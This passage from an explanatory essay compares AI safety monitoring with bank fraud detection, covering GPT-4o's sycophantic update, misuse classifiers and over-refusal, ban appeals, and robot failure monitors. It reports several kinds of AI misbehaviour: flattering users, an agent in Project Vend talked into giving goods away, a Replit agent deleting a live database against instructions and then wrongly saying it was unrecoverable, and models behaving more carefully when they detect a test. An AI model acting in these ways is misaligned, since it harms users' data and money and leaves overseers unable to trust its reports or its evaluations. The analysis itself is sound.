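In another case the model itself had changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

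OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of how this happened. During training, software rates the model's answers and adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new rating, together with other changes, weakened the main rating that had limited flattery. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of the buttons.

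The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users, and their ratings and usage looked good. User approval therefore helped both to shape the model and to get it released. A shop that forecasts demand from sales makes a similar mistake, because it also relies on an easily recorded substitute for what it wants to measure. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

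The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Rollback worked here because the damage showed within days and the old model was better.

Users noticed all these declines before the companies' tests detected them, much as cardholders discover frauds that a bank has missed. The companies' own updates caused the declines, and none of the cases shows a model getting worse because the world had changed. The cases therefore support the earlier warnings about releases and surrounding software much more than the warnings about ageing.

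### Misuse detectors and rare events

AI companies also scan requests for signs of misuse, such as asking for help with a cyberattack, using detectors that closely resemble a bank's. Many of Anthropic's detectors are versions of Claude, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A more capable detector still faces the base-rate problem, because nearly all of the users it screens are harmless.

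The companies publish little that resembles a false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) gives the closest figure, reporting that one of Anthropic's detection systems refused 0.05% of live traffic. This counts all refusals, right or wrong, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%, which is half the rate at which Stripe says it blocks honest payments. Even so, most of the refusals could be mistakes. Nobody has published what share of requests are harmful, but if it were one in 100,000, a million requests would include 10 harmful ones and lead to 500 refusals, so at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

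Other reported improvements lack a starting point. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained detector later reduced these blocks by about 85%. The company doesn't say how many of the original blocks were mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the old and new detectors missed.

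For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because it had changed its policy to let people use the model to look for software vulnerabilities. An AI company decides which uses count as harmful, whereas a bank can't make a fraudulent payment honest by changing its rules.

The broad biology block is easier to defend than Bank of America's filter, because a missed request could do enormous harm. A false positive often inconveniences the user only a little, since a less capable model answers instead. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also sends some suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model. It says only that it expects this to affect a very small share of traffic. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity, which is a hold in the sense used earlier.

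Users can object to such a step only if they know about it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic agreed only after a backlash to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request on national security grounds.

### What the count of reversed bans can show

A ban is harsher, because it can cut a person off from their work and past conversations. Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The figures below come from *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The campaign site No AI Lockout also reproduces the appeal figures for late 2025.

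| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise. The bans cover more than dangerous use, since the company can also close an account for breaking its terms of service or connecting from a country it doesn't serve.

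The reversals don't show how many bans were wrong. If the 42,000 reversed bans were the only mistakes, 0.4% of bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the share would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The first estimate may be too low, because an honest user may move to a competitor instead of appealing, and the second may be too high, because spammers with hundreds of disposable accounts may not bother to appeal. Even a correct count of wrongful bans would give only the precision of the bans, not their false positive rate or recall.

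A rejected appeal does not prove that the ban was right either. OpenAI admitted on its status page that a fault had suspended some accounts by mistake on 5 June 2026. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) gives the dates of the page's updates. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained about a suspension that had stayed in place after an appeal. A support employee replied that staff might have processed the appeal before the wider repair. The Russian news report *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) describes a paying customer who said that OpenAI had rejected two appeals within minutes. If that is accurate, it is hard to see how a person could have examined the case.

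Public attention can work better than the official route. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at the Latin American payments company Belo. The notice cited "a high volume of signals" without describing them. Anthropic restored access more than 15 hours after a complaint by Belo's technology chief spread widely online, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Some Bank of America customers had also bypassed the state agency by drawing public attention.

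OpenAI publishes even less about its bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists government requests and child-safety reports, but no overall totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company's European figures are hard to use because they count warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one item, as the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains. Either company could produce a better estimate by having staff review a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

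### When an agent runs a shop or a database

The nearest equivalent to automated stock ordering is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in the spring of 2025, the agent chose products, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's June 2025 account, the agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods. At one point it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

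A supermarket's ordering program can't make most of these mistakes. It may order too little if its stock record is wrong, but customers can't persuade it to give the stock away. The agent could hold a conversation, which let it find unusual products on request but also let customers exploit it.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer Claude models and had better records of stock and costs. The agent also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic opened more shops in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The company attributed much of the improvement to the required checks, but it had also changed the models and records, so the trial doesn't show how much each change helped. A second agent, added as a manager, approved most requests for lenient treatment of customers. It was a weak safeguard, perhaps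 because a similar model is likely to share the first agent's weaknesses. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so an ordinary shop might have lost less money in the first phase.

Mistakes can be much more serious when an agent controls a live computer system. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

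Only a written instruction protected this database from the agent. A cap on the number of actions would limit a faulty fraud system, but it would not have helped here because a single command can delete everything. Separate databases and tested backups offer better protection because they work whatever the agent does. OpenAI treats data destruction as a specific risk of its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and trains the model to avoid it. This training should make such accidents rarer, but backups are still necessary.

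Human review can also disappear by accident, with much the same result as when HMRC deliberately postponed its payroll check. The chat platform Discord compares uploads with a database of known harmful material, and a moderator normally checks a match before the company suspends anyone. A fault skipped this step, and from May 2026 Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, according to Level Up's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026).

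### Robot monitors that keep learning

Robots provide a closer test of the earlier claims about drift. Some newer robots use a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate failure monitor uses the model's internal signals to give each attempt a risk score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually train the monitor once and don't update it.

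In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms running four such models. They used AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, to measure how well a monitor's scores separated failed from successful attempts at the same task. An unchanged monitor averaged 0.62 on the task it had learned, but 0.54, little better than guessing, after a switch to another task or another version of the robot's model. Moving the threshold could not fix this, because the scores barely separated failures from successes.

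Their alternative keeps most of the monitor fixed but uses the result of each attempt to recalculate the last layer. After a switch, it averaged 0.66. It did no better than the unchanged monitor in the first ten attempts, but with more results to learn from, it reached 0.71 in attempts 21 to 30, compared with 0.51 for the unchanged monitor. Before any switch, however, the updated monitor averaged 0.56, below the unchanged one.

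The threshold adjusts too, but only after successful attempts, because only these can produce a false alarm. If M is the highest score in the attempt and τ the threshold, the rule is

new τ = τ + 0.05 × (A − 0.10)

where A is 1 if M was above τ and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one successful attempt in ten sets off an alarm, which is the target.

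In simulation, the false positive rate was 8% to 9% overall, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the colours of the objects changed together, which the researchers call compound drift. Up to 78% of attempts failed under these conditions. At that rate, a block of 60 attempts contains only about 13 successes, so the threshold has few chances to adjust. The researchers prove that the long-run false positive rate stays within 21/N of the target after N successes. That is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but more than 100 after 13, which guarantees nothing.

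The monitor therefore raised the most false alarms when the robot was failing most and staff would be busiest. The experiment has not yet run on a live robot, and there were too few real recordings to measure false alarms. The experiment also assumes that every attempt runs to its end. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the attempt would have failed, so only attempts that were not stopped can be labelled.

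### Where the comparison fails

The robot monitor can keep learning because each attempt ends in success or failure. Many tasks given to language models have no such clear result. Two competent readers may disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important, and the GPT-4o users who pressed thumbs-up were accurately reporting what they liked. A company can have people grade a sample of answers, but the measured error rate then depends on the graders' standards as well as on the model. Deng's calculation of whether a system has enough evidence to act alone would still work with such grades, but its limit would apply only to errors that the graders recognise.

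An agent may reach the correct result but delete a file it should have kept along the way, so Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring each step as well as the result. Different kinds of steps also carry different risks. A bank can set one limit for approvals and another for blocks, but an agent may read a document, send an email and change a database within a minute. Thousands of successful harmless steps are poor evidence that an agent should be allowed to delete data.

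The models also change faster than the evidence arrives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. If a task's outcome took 80 days to become known, as in the stolen-card example, the first results for Opus 4.6 would arrive after Opus 4.7 had been released. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch. Frequent replacement reduces the risk of using an outdated model, but it weakens the assumption that the error rate can rise only slowly from month to month. A new model may behave differently from the old one as soon as it is introduced.

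Silent trials are less informative for agents too. Two fraud models can score the same payment, but an agent's second step depends on what happened after its first. If the silent agent would have sent a different email from the live one, nobody knows what reply it would have received, so the two can't be compared on the rest of the task.

A language model may also recognise from clues, such as an implausible company name, that it is being tested, and behave more carefully than it otherwise would. A fraud model, by contrast, gives the same payment the same score in a test and in live use. Good behaviour by a language model in a staged scenario is therefore weaker evidence about live use. This matters less for faults such as misrouted requests, which lower the quality of answers whether or not the model detects the test.

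### Can newer systems help with the old problems?

Language models can read logs, code and written explanations that older detectors could not use. Several human reviewers and automated tools had missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had related code from other parts of the system, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

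This is a single bug, and the engineers already knew where it was. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged, which matters because serious bugs, like frauds, are rare.

Learned detectors can also find things that data matching can't. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 12,614 reports of child abuse images to the American clearing house for such reports after comparing uploads with a database of known images. A machine learning classifier led to another 2,018 reports of images that were not in the database. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these reports investigators confirmed, so the figures don't show how often the classifier was right.

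Explaining alarms looks like a promising use for AI agents, because the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested often could not explain even their correct decisions. An agent could collect the relevant records before an analyst opens the case. But it might also write a convincing explanation that is wrong, and an analyst with five minutes per alert would have little time to check it. A fair trial would count the real threats that analysts dismissed after reading the agent's explanations, as well as the time saved.
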